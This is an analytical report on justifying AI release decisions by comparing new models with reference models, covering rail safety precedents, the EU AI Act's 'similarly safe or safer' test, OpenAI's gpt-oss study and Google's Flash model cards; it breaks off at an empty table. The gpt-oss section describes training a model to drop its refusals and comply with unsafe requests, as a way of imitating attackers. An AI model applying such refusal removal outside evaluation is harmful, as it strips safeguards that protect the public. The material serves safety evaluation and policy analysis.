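# Justifying AI risk thresholds by comparison with similar models, and how independent the comparisons are

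## What it means to justify a threshold by comparison

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models have to decide, before each release, whether the new model is safe enough and which precautions it needs. Regulators face the same decision. Both often decide by comparison, arguing that the new model is no more dangerous than one people already accept or use. They usually make this claim in a single sentence, "no riskier than model X", and leave most of their reasoning unstated.

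Suppose a developer tests a new model, M, on questions about handling dangerous pathogens, and M answers 40 per cent correctly. An older model, R, answered 45 per cent correctly. The developer released R a year ago after judging its risk acceptable, and now concludes that M's risk is acceptable too. R is a comparator, which is what someone measures a new model against, either another model or the world without the new model. R is also a reference model, which is a comparator whose risk someone has already judged acceptable. Inferring from the two scores that M's risk is acceptable requires four premises.

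1. The assessment of R was right. If the developer misjudged R, the comparison carries the mistake over to M. A year without visible harm counts for something, but not for much when the harm in question is rare.
2. The tests capture the risk. A quiz on pathogens measures knowledge. An attacker may need help with planning, buying equipment or rescuing a failed experiment, and two models with equal quiz scores can differ there.
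3. The developer tested M and R alike. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting or further training. M may score lower only because the testers tried less hard.
4. The differences that nobody tested do not matter. M may reach more users than R, connect to more tools, or give way more easily to people who try to get round its refusals.

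Let r be a model's true risk, T the most risk anyone should accept, and s the model's true ability on the tested skill. Then r = f(s) + u, where f(s) is the part of the risk that grows with that ability and u is the risk from everything outside the test. The test reports s − e, where e is the ability that elicitation failed to bring out. If M's reported score is no higher than R's, it follows only that s(M) ≤ s(R) + e(M) − e(R). To conclude that r(M) ≤ T, the developer also needs e(M) ≤ e(R), u(M) ≤ u(R) and r(R) ≤ T, and f must rise with the tested ability and be the same for both models. If M scores far below R, slightly weaker elicitation of M does little to undermine the conclusion. A wrong assessment of R is harder to compensate for, because nobody then knows how far r(R) is above T.

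### Thresholds, and why developers compare

Much of this reasoning concerns capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, one threshold might be the ability to give real help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon, and another the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. Safeguards, which laws and company frameworks also call mitigations, are measures that reduce misuse, theft or loss of control of a model.

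Such thresholds are a proxy for the probability of a catastrophe, which developers cannot measure well. Conventional risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for the most advanced AI, says this method fails if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity would appear infinite. To address this, the paper proposes the British principle ALARP, under which the owner of a risk reduces it "as low as reasonably practicable" and may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

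The probability term is just as problematic, even in industries with long accident records. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which sets out how railways must assess changes, requires no further reduction for technical failures that could kill once their rate is at or below 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. That is one failure in more than a hundred thousand years of continuous running. In *Is it safe enough?*, presented at a railway safety conference, van Veen (2014) doubted that testing would uncover even a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷, and added that most of the input data for an entirely new system would be educated guesses.

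Differences look easier. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system but have no record of which past decisions were correct. Their central quantity is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to its total risk:

MR = R(new) − R(baseline)

R here is a list of separate risks, including safety, security, fairness and cost, so a new system can do better on some and worse on others. Subtraction is useful because unknowns common to both systems cancel out. For example, nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack with a chatbot's help, but if the number is the same for both models, the developer can rank them without knowing it.

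But a comparison measures only the difference in risk between systems, not the level of risk. If the baseline risk is unacceptable, a new system that adds nothing to it still leaves the risk unacceptable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people usually judge the outputs of existing systems acceptable because no major failure has followed or because nothing better exists, and that they rarely quantify the risks. The method assumes that existing systems are acceptable, so it cannot also provide evidence that they are.

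### Four uses and several baselines

Comparison does four different jobs in decisions about AI risk, and the premises do not weigh equally in all of them.

A comparison can define a threshold. For example, a developer may write that a model crosses the threshold when it gives a novice much more help than textbooks and search engines do. The developer then only has to describe those sources well enough for others to measure the difference, and nobody has to show that they are safe.

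A comparison can also show that a model is below an existing threshold, as in the example of M and R. This use of comparison depends on all four premises.

A developer can use a comparison to justify lighter duties, such as fewer tests or shorter reports, when its new model resembles an accepted one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes such a provision for "similarly safe or safer" models. Mistakes are harder to catch when comparisons are used this way, because the developer skips some of the tests that might have exposed them.

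Finally, a developer can lower its safeguards because others have. The argument is that strict protections on its own model prevent little harm if a rival has released an equally capable model with few protections. This argument can hold even if the rival's model is unacceptable, but only if the people who would misuse M can get the rival's model, would turn to it, and would do as much damage with it. Critics object that companies reasoning in this way can lead one another to keep weakening their safeguards.

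In each use, someone has to choose the baseline, the situation from which they count marginal risk. Human performance is the oldest choice. Automated driving has a well-developed version, which the *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) calls a "positive risk balance" and which requires the automated system to do statistically better than human drivers. Another choice is the world as it was in an earlier year, for instance before capable chatbots. This baseline has the advantage of staying fixed, but it becomes harder to reconstruct as fewer people work without AI.

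A developer can instead use its own previous model as the baseline. It has full access to that model and can run the same tests with the same effort, so the premise of equal testing is easier to meet. With a rival's model, the developer often has to work through a public interface, knows little about the training, and faces a baseline that changes whenever the rival releases a new model. Chen and colleagues add a baseline of no system at all, and they ask evaluators to report the difference against each declared baseline separately. Separate reporting is sensible because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still add considerable risk compared with having neither.

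### The older practice in rail

Railway engineers argued for safety by comparison long before language models existed. Their best-known version is the French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), which the *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* lists among the acceptance criteria widely used outside automated driving. French law sets a duty of the same form for metros, trams and similar systems, called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*). A 2017 decree requires every new system, and every modified part of an old one, to be at least equivalent in overall safety to the existing level or to systems that do a comparable job. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide first issued in 2006 by STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to meet this duty.

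Under the guide, a reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. It must also resemble the new system in function and operating conditions, so engineers compare metros with metros and trams with trams. The applicant must show that its list of differences between the two systems is complete, and must address any change in good engineering practice since the reference system was built. Equivalence to an unsatisfactory system cannot justify opening a new line.

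STRMTG also restricts what "overall" may mean. An applicant may not claim credit for travellers who switch from cars to the safer tram, because that would lower the standard for future trams towards that of roads. It also may not offset a higher risk of derailment or fire, which can kill many people at once, with fewer accidents to single pedestrians. These rules stop an applicant from passing by choosing a lenient baseline or by using an average to hide a higher risk of disaster. AI developers face the same temptations when they compare models.

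Under European Union rules for the main railways, a company that proposes a change can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The European Commission defines a reference system as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". The reference system must still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and be used under similar operational and environmental conditions. If it meets these requirements, the risks it covers count as acceptable. Where the new system deviates from the reference, the company must use another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate to show that the new system is at least as safe.

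These conditions mostly support two of the premises in the example of M and R. Proof in use supports the assessment of R, and the rules on similarity and deviations address untested differences. But van Veen says the procedure assumes that the current situation is safe. His example of an easy comparison is the station platform, which builders have built in much the same way for more than 170 years.

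AI models rarely have anything like that record, and the French rules for automated road vehicles indicate what follows when a record is missing. STRMTG's *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)* extends the principle to these vehicles. STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* prescribes a detailed risk analysis for innovative equipment that has no applicable standard for the complete system and no acceptable reference system. Under such a rule, a developer whose model is more capable than any before it would have to return to the kind of direct estimate that comparison was meant to avoid.

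### Comparative arguments in safety cases

The same reasoning has entered AI through the safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers have long written safety cases. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies to find out how people build them for AI. They sorted the contents of safety cases into claims (what the author asserts), evidence (test results, field data, expert judgement) and arguments (the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims).

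Lee and colleagues distinguish absolute claims, such as "the system is acceptably safe", from marginal ones, such as "the system is at least as safe as the version it replaces". Marginal claims rest on comparison, which they divide into two forms. A statistical comparison claims, for example, that a system's error rate is no higher than the human rate, at 95 per cent confidence. An analogy claims that X is similar to Y, Y is safe, and therefore X is safe. The argument about M and R uses both forms, since it compares measured scores and then relies on an analogy for everything the scores leave out. Lee and colleagues note that the analogy gets weaker as the two systems diverge in architecture or context.

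The paper finds comparative arguments in only 14 of the 112 studies it classifies, nine explicit and five inferred. It mainly criticizes the premise about R, because authors who claim "no worse than" a baseline often don't say what assurance the baseline system had, or don't set a numerical limit. One of the paper's own examples has this weakness. It concludes that a new language model is "safe and acceptable" because the model equals or beats widely used ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. Wide use doesn't show that anyone has assessed a product's risk and found it tolerable.

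To repair such arguments, Lee and colleagues ask that a safety case name the comparator, justify the choice, and show that the difference Δ between the two systems stays within a limit δ at a stated level of confidence. This limit, called the equivalence margin, is the largest difference in score that still counts as no difference. They try the method on a government office that replaced one of its two human tender reviewers with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, human pairs were inconsistent in 3.0 per cent of reviews and human-model pairs in 2.8 per cent, a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points.

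The result favours the model, but the case study's 5 per cent margin adds little support. The paper compares the margin with the model's 2.8 per cent inconsistency rate, not with the difference of −0.2 points between the model and the human reviewers. Applied to the difference, a margin of five points would have passed a system with 8 per cent inconsistency, nearly three times the human rate. Consistency is also a limited measure of safety, since two reviewers can agree on a bad decision. The designers did take one precaution that matters for every comparison of this kind. They kept past tender decisions out of the model's training, because a model trained on them would have agreed with the human reviewers more often without judging any better.

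Comparisons between AI models seldom include that precaution. Models often share a lineage, meaning the weights, training data, outputs used for training, and methods they inherit from earlier models. Chen and colleagues warn that methods based on agreement may be invalid when one system has been trained on the other's data. A shared lineage may also increase error correlation, the degree to which two models, or two assessments, are wrong on the same things in the same way. If M matches R under those conditions, it is unclear how much the developer has learned about M beyond what it had already assumed about R.

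## The European Union's test for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's AI Act uses comparison to decide which general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) need the closest supervision. It places extra duties on providers, the companies that put models on the market, when a model has "systemic risk". A model is classified this way mainly because it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

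The comparators in this definition change each time a company releases a better model, so the threshold rises with the frontier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the term does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A model that belonged to the class in 2025 might fall outside it if released in 2028, though it would help an attacker just as much. The definition directs supervision towards the newest and least understood models, but it does not establish what level of dangerous ability is unacceptable.

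Training compute is easier for regulators to count. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). This number stays fixed until the Commission amends it, while the capability level set by the definition keeps changing. The independent experts who drafted the safety rules in the EU's code of practice described this mismatch in a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of those rules. They wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to set up a quick and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption.

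### Arguing that a model is not at the frontier

The Act already lets providers contest a model's classification as presenting systemic risk. Under *Article 52* (European Commission edition), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for that classification, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The Commission rejects arguments that lack sufficient support.

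According to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can make this case by showing that its model does not match the most advanced models at the time of notification. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training methods. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so the case is harder to make for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations than for one trained with just over 10²⁵.

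This argument needs fewer premises than "no riskier than model X". The provider claims only that M is less capable than the frontier models, so nobody has to show that those models are safe. But the argument still needs tests that capture the relevant capabilities and equal effort in testing M and the frontier models, since weak elicitation of M would help the provider's case. Facts about a model's size and training are useful because they do not depend on how hard anyone tested it.

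At this stage, the Commission will not exclude a model from the class because of safeguards, such as filtering its answers or training it to refuse dangerous requests. Those measures are part of the provider's separate duty to reduce the risk, and submitting arguments does not suspend that duty. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

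### What counts as a safe reference model

A provider whose model stays in the class can still use comparison to lighten its duties through the code of practice. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

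*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the normal procedure in that chapter. Before release, a company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them through tests and risk modelling, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The company also brings in independent external evaluators and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Appendix 2 relaxes parts of this procedure for a "similarly safe or safer model", which the company compares with a "safe reference model".

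The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The chapter specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must add any others it identifies. M may therefore be similar to R for manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

To serve as a reference, R must meet one of two conditions. The first is that R has completed the full procedure, the company found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The evidence that r(R) ≤ T is then a documented assessment, although the company made it and the AI Office need not have approved it. The second is that R was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025.

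The company also needs "sufficient visibility" into R's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Samwald and colleagues assume that a company has this visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters. Finally, the company must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that R's risks are unacceptable. A serious incident or a worrying new test result could therefore disqualify R even if it meets the other conditions.

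Appendix 2 does not directly address whether M, once it has the status, can serve as the reference for a later model. However, its rules for a lost reference treat a similarly safe model as one that may have skipped parts of the full procedure, whereas a reference released since the Code must have completed it. On that reading, every comparison must be with a fully assessed model or one released before the Code, so a company could not move from model to model in small steps, each slightly riskier than the last.

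### What makes another model similar enough

The company must first look for new routes to harm, using the chapter's process for identifying risks. It must not reasonably foresee a scenario for M that differs materially from those for R. This covers part of u, the risk from everything outside the tests. For example, the scenario would be different if M had the same test scores as R but ran on a user's own laptop, where the company cannot watch for misuse or cut off an attacker.

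M's scores must also be no higher than R's on all relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which have to be at least state of the art. A company therefore cannot offset a higher score on one test with a lower score on another, a kind of trade that STRMTG also restricts. However, scores count as equal "within a negligible margin of error", which the chapter does not quantify, and a company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Judging whether an increase is material requires knowing how capability translates into risk, and a company that knew this well would have less need of a comparison.

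The test's weak point is its light-weight benchmarks. Samwald and colleagues list evaluation methods ranging from question-and-answer sets to human uplift studies, which measure how much more people achieve with a model's help. Light-weight benchmarks presumably fall near the question-and-answer end of that range. They can show convincingly that M is far less capable than R, but they are much less informative when the two models are close in capability.

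The Code does better on elicitation. A company must run the benchmarks under the chapter's ordinary evaluation rules, which require state-of-the-art elicitation and at least as much effort as relevant attackers could manage. This brings e(M), the part of M's ability that testing fails to bring out, closer to zero. If testing brings out everything M can do, weak elicitation of R does not undermine the comparison, because it only lowers the score that M has to stay under.

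The company must also know of no difference between M and R that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. This includes differences in safeguards, which the Commission ignores when it decides whether a model belongs to the class. If M is weaker than R but its refusals are much easier to bypass, the company must take that into account. The condition covers only known differences. Unlike STRMTG, Appendix 2 does not require a complete list of differences, so a company that investigates less may find it easier to qualify. A company's claim not to know of a difference is least plausible when R is one of its own models.

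To allow for uncertainty, Samwald and colleagues require "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which a company has to apply when judging the benchmark scores, the differences between the models and its visibility into R. This margin conflicts with the allowance for negligible error. Suppose R scores 45 per cent and the difference between two scores could easily be off by three points. A company relying on the allowance might pass M at 46 per cent, while one applying a margin for the same error would require M to score 42 or less. The chapter does not explain how to combine the two, but its introduction tells companies to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading.

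A model can also lose its status as a reference, for instance because new tests reveal abilities that the company had missed. The company then has six months to find another reference for M or to complete every step that M had skipped. During that time M can stay on the market without, for example, an external evaluation. The six months do not apply to a model with known unacceptable risks, because a separate measure requires the company to make those risks acceptable before proceeding, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model. The company may also have to update M's Model Report after a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, which by the chapter's definition includes R. This is sensible, since a flaw found in R may well exist in M.

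### What the status saves a company

The exemptions are scattered across the chapter, and they differ in how widely the similarity must hold.

| Stage | What the company no longer has to do | Where M must be similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Have independent external evaluators test M | For the risk in question |
| After release | Give independent evaluators free access to M's most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards | For the risk in question |
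| Every six months | Send the AI Office an updated Model Report, a duty that applies only to a company's most capable models | For every identified risk |
| Publication of the Model Report | Publish a summary, where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The chapter does not specify which risks |
| Publication of the safety framework | Publish a summary, under the same condition | All of the company's models must have the status |

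These exemptions mainly spare the company scrutiny by outsiders. It must still run its own tests, estimate risks and maintain safeguards. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report before release, and the report must justify how R and M meet each condition.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption because qualified evaluators are scarce enough that Samwald and colleagues include a rule for companies that search for one and fail. If evaluators spend weeks on a slightly smaller version of a model they have already examined, they have less time for models that can do something new. But outside evaluators are most useful for finding what a company has overlooked, and a company can claim the exemption on the ground that it knows of no important difference. The AI Office still receives the reports, but its capacity to check them is uncertain. In their July 2025 statement, the Code's drafters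 recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and described employees who constantly had to meet urgent deadlines.

Commitment 6, on protecting models from theft, separately exempts a company from applying the chapter's security measures to M if M's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody has to show that the downloadable model is safe. The reasoning is presumably that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. This holds if M is inferior in every respect that matters to the thief, but the chapter does not require a comparison for each risk. For example, M could be weaker overall but better at finding flaws in software.

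Commitment 7, on Model Reports, reduces some of the reporting burden whether or not a model is similar to another. A company may refer to information it has already given the AI Office. It may also cover several models in one report if the assessment of one makes sense only with reference to the others.

### A small model released beside a large one

The test applies most naturally to a family of models. Suppose a company releases a large model, R, and a small, cheaper and faster one, M, and both exceed the compute threshold. The company trained M in a separate run, partly on R's outputs. The separate run matters because, under the European Commission's guidelines, whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run is legally the same model.

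R becomes a reference only when the AI Office has received its Model Report. A company acting in good faith may deliver the complete report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. If it does so for R, it may have no valid reference when M launches.

In an invented example about the risk of cyberattacks, M scores lower than R on questions about software vulnerabilities (58 per cent against 70) and on a set of hacking exercises (36 per cent against 45), but higher on a test of writing working attack code (41 per cent against 40). The company has to argue that the one-point increase is within a negligible margin of error or too small to affect the risk. If it applies a proper safety margin, M probably does not qualify as similarly safe or safer.

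Even without the third test, the company would need to consider M's low price. Suppose M costs a tenth as much to run as R, so an attacker can afford ten times as many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 36 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same exercises. But a model with a lower score could still be more dangerous if it is cheap enough to run many times, and the chapter lists scalability among the possible sources of systemic risk. The company would also have to check whether M's refusals are as robust as R's, since training on R's outputs does not guarantee that M acquires R's safeguards.

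The company might conclude that M is similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. It would then need external evaluators for the cyber risk alone, and after release it would have to give independent evaluators access to M for that risk. It is less certain whether the company would have to publish a summary of M's Model Report, because the exemption does not specify how many risks M must be similarly safe for. If the company also let users download M, it would probably need a full assessment for both risks, because it could no longer monitor how people used the model.

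### Which references companies can use

The visibility condition leads companies to compare new models with their own earlier ones, because they seldom know enough about a rival's. Even when a rival publishes a model's parameters, it may not release the training data and test results. This makes it hard for a company to obtain the status by comparing its model with one from a competitor with lower standards.

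But a company that compares M with its own R relies on its earlier judgement of R. If its staff overlooked a danger in R, they may overlook it again in M, especially if they use the same benchmarks and built M from R's data or outputs. A full assessment of R should have included external evaluators, who might have caught the mistake, but the company then applies their verdict on R to M without a new check. The condition also favours established companies. A newcomer has no earlier model of its own to use for comparison, so its first model in the class will normally need the full procedure.

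Using models released before the Code as references is harder to defend. The clause allows them even though the full procedure did not exist when companies released them, so they may never have been through it. In July 2025 the Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three meet the clause's requirement about history. Their developers may have assessed them carefully, but the clause does not require this. It also sets no minimum period of use, so a model released on 9 July 2025 would qualify, whereas STRMTG requires a two-year record.

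The drafters presumably included the clause because no model could have completed the new procedure by the day of publication. Without it, companies would have had to reassess a whole generation of models before making any comparison. However, the European Commission's guidelines give providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the Act. Until then, a company can justify a new model as safe enough by comparing it with an old one that has not yet had to meet the Act's requirements. The new model cannot be more capable than the old one, beyond the small allowances, so the clause does not help with frontier models. It will mostly help companies that release small models as capable as the large ones of 2025.

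### Company frameworks and enforcement

Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a safety framework that describes how they manage risk. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has released a template for such frameworks. The template's risk assessment part includes a section titled "Similarly safe or safer models". METR notes that the template combines example language with placeholders and does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

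The Code does not specifically require this section, because a company must justify its use of the test in each model's Model Report. Putting the rules in the framework is still useful, because a company that names its benchmarks and the width of its safety margin in advance cannot adjust them after seeing M's scores.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to its guidelines, the Commission can request information, evaluate models, order a company to recall one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company cannot rely on signing the Code for protection, because adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The power to evaluate models matters most for this test because it allows the Commission to repeat a company's comparison of M and R using benchmarks that the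 company did not choose.

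## How developers argue from comparison that a model is below a threshold

Developers also compare models under their own safety policies, in which they set both the threshold and the rules for deciding whether a model has reached it. OpenAI has published the most fully documented example. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and train further. OpenAI could not recall the models after release or monitor how people used them, so it had to judge in advance what an attacker might turn them into.

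Developers of other open-weight models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the refusal rate describes only the released version, and an attacker can train the refusals away. To imitate such an attacker, the OpenAI team gave the larger gpt-oss model extra training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, and trained it further on problems in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

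### Two arguments in one study

Wallace and colleagues asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and whether it advanced the frontier of biological and cyber capabilities. They also asked how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores, and how easily someone could do this once the model was public.

The relevant threshold is the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The team used o3 as an upper comparator because OpenAI had judged this closed model of its own to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If gpt-oss remains weaker than o3 even after hostile training, it should be below High too. This argument has the same form as the one about M and R, and it depends on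 OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These comparisons concern marginal risk, which here means the risk gpt-oss adds beyond that of models attackers can already download.

### What the tests found

For biology, the team ran four tests of its own, covering practical laboratory knowledge that rarely appears in print, mistakes in written laboratory procedures, long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experiments that had gone wrong. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three.

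The results against the three open-weight models were closer. The retrained gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on mistakes in procedures, and within the noise of all three on the long answers. Its clearest lead was on failed experiments, where both it and the original gpt-oss were ahead of all three by a statistically significant amount. Memorised web pages would help least on that test, because OpenAI had asked experts with doctorates to write up procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online.

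SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, contributed four further tests. On average across these, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. These results are less favourable to OpenAI than those from its own tests, on most of which gpt-oss scored below o3.

For cybersecurity, the team used hacking competition problems and five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. It kept the professional-level problems out of the training. Retraining raised gpt-oss's score on these problems only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. Every model scored 0 per cent on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

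The two models' scores of zero are evidence that both are below the threshold, though they don't show which is more capable. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve all five networks, and they regard poor results there as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own. This evidence doesn't depend on a comparison with o3.

The team also tried other ways of raising the cyber scores, but none added more than four percentage points. It estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system.

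In cybersecurity, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3. It therefore did not measure how much gpt-oss adds to the hacking ability of existing open-weight models, and its argument about marginal risk rests on the biology results. In biology, Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The study's findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

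### Which way the caveats push

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the hostile training or the tools that gpt-oss received. They probably left more of the rivals' ability undiscovered, making e(R) larger than e(M), so the rivals look weaker than they would be if an attacker trained and equipped them. Equal treatment would probably have shrunk gpt-oss's lead of 3 to 5 points, so this caveat strengthens the claim that gpt-oss adds little.

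The outside tests included only one open-weight rival, DeepSeek R1-0528, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. This gap, too, biases the comparison against OpenAI's conclusion. Adding rivals could only have raised the best open-weight score or left it unchanged, so the true lead over the best rival may have been smaller than the reported one. But the outside evidence on marginal risk comes from a single rival, and the two later releases show how quickly such a baseline can go out of date.

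Other limitations bias the results in OpenAI's favour. The team had fairly little training material on the dangerous subjects, gave the model only basic tools, and did not restore the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A determined attacker might therefore get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, in which case both comparisons understate the model's capabilities.

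OpenAI's o4-mini, trained without the same reduction in biological material, did about as well as gpt-oss on the biology tests once the team had removed both models' refusals in the same way. This suggests that an attacker would gain little in the short term by training gpt-oss on the filtered texts. However, an open-weight model stays available as methods of drawing out its abilities improve. OpenAI can retest a closed model and restrict it, but it cannot restrict copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

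Some of the measurements were also noisy, with confidence intervals several points wide. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to conclude that two models are comparable. They do not state how large a lead over the rivals would have counted as a significant advance, or how many points on a test correspond to a real increase in danger. They therefore called the marginal risk "small" by judging scores they had already seen. That judgement may be right, but the study offers no evidence to settle a disagreement with a reader who thinks 5 points matter in this field.

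The weakest premise in the comparison with o3 is that o3 itself is below High. The month before the study, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If OpenAI judged both products correctly, the threshold lay between them, and a model that matches o3 on outside tests is below the threshold by at most the gap between the two. The team also put less effort into drawing out o3's abilities than those of gpt-oss. It used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests, but reports no hostile training of it. If o3 has undiscovered abilities, gpt-oss is more likely to be weaker than o3, but o3 is also less likely to be below High.

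Even if every premise about ability holds, the comparison shows only that gpt-oss is below a capability threshold. gpt-oss could still be riskier than o3, because OpenAI can block a user of o3 but not a user of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues recognise that factors besides test scores may matter, such as how easy a model is to retrain. They also warn that a series of open-weight releases, none of them a clear step up, could gradually reach the High threshold, and they ask developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

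### Google's Flash models

OpenAI tested gpt-oss extensively for the risks in question, but a developer with a family of models can avoid much of that work by assessing the most capable one and applying the result to the others. Google DeepMind does this with its Flash models, which are faster and cheaper than its Pro models. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines the company's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research.

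The simplest version of the argument appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached none of the critical levels. Gemini 3 Flash was built on Gemini 3 Pro and was less capable, so Google relied on the Pro results and judged Flash acceptable to deploy. Google tested Flash separately for ordinary content safety, including child safety, but reports no results from Flash itself for severe risks.

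If Google is right that Pro is below the capability thresholds, and Flash is weaker in every risk domain, then Flash is below them too. Google controls both models, so it could easily run the same tests on each. But it supports its claim about Flash with a general statement instead of a score for each domain, so readers cannot check that Flash is weaker in all of them.

In 2026 Google could no longer simply call its Flash models less capable than the reference model, because they had begun to overtake it on some tests. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model card from May, reports that the new model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of operating a computer by typed commands (76.2 per cent against 70.3) but trailed it on difficult academic questions (40.2 against 44.4). Google instead wrote that Flash showed no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in matters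 of severe risk, and concluded that it was unlikely to reach any critical level.

This claim is harder to check than a claim that one score is lower than another, because whether an increase is material depends on a margin, which Google does not give. Google refers to assessments that support the claim but does not publish their scores. In one domain, cyberattacks, it tested 3.5 Flash directly because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold, a warning level below the critical one. It found 3.5 Flash below the critical level.

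Google used the same reasoning for two models it released in July. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) again combines an inference from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a direct cyber test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), which covers the cheaper model, reports only the inference. Google's published scores show that the two models compare differently with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro (reference) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
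|---|---|---|---|
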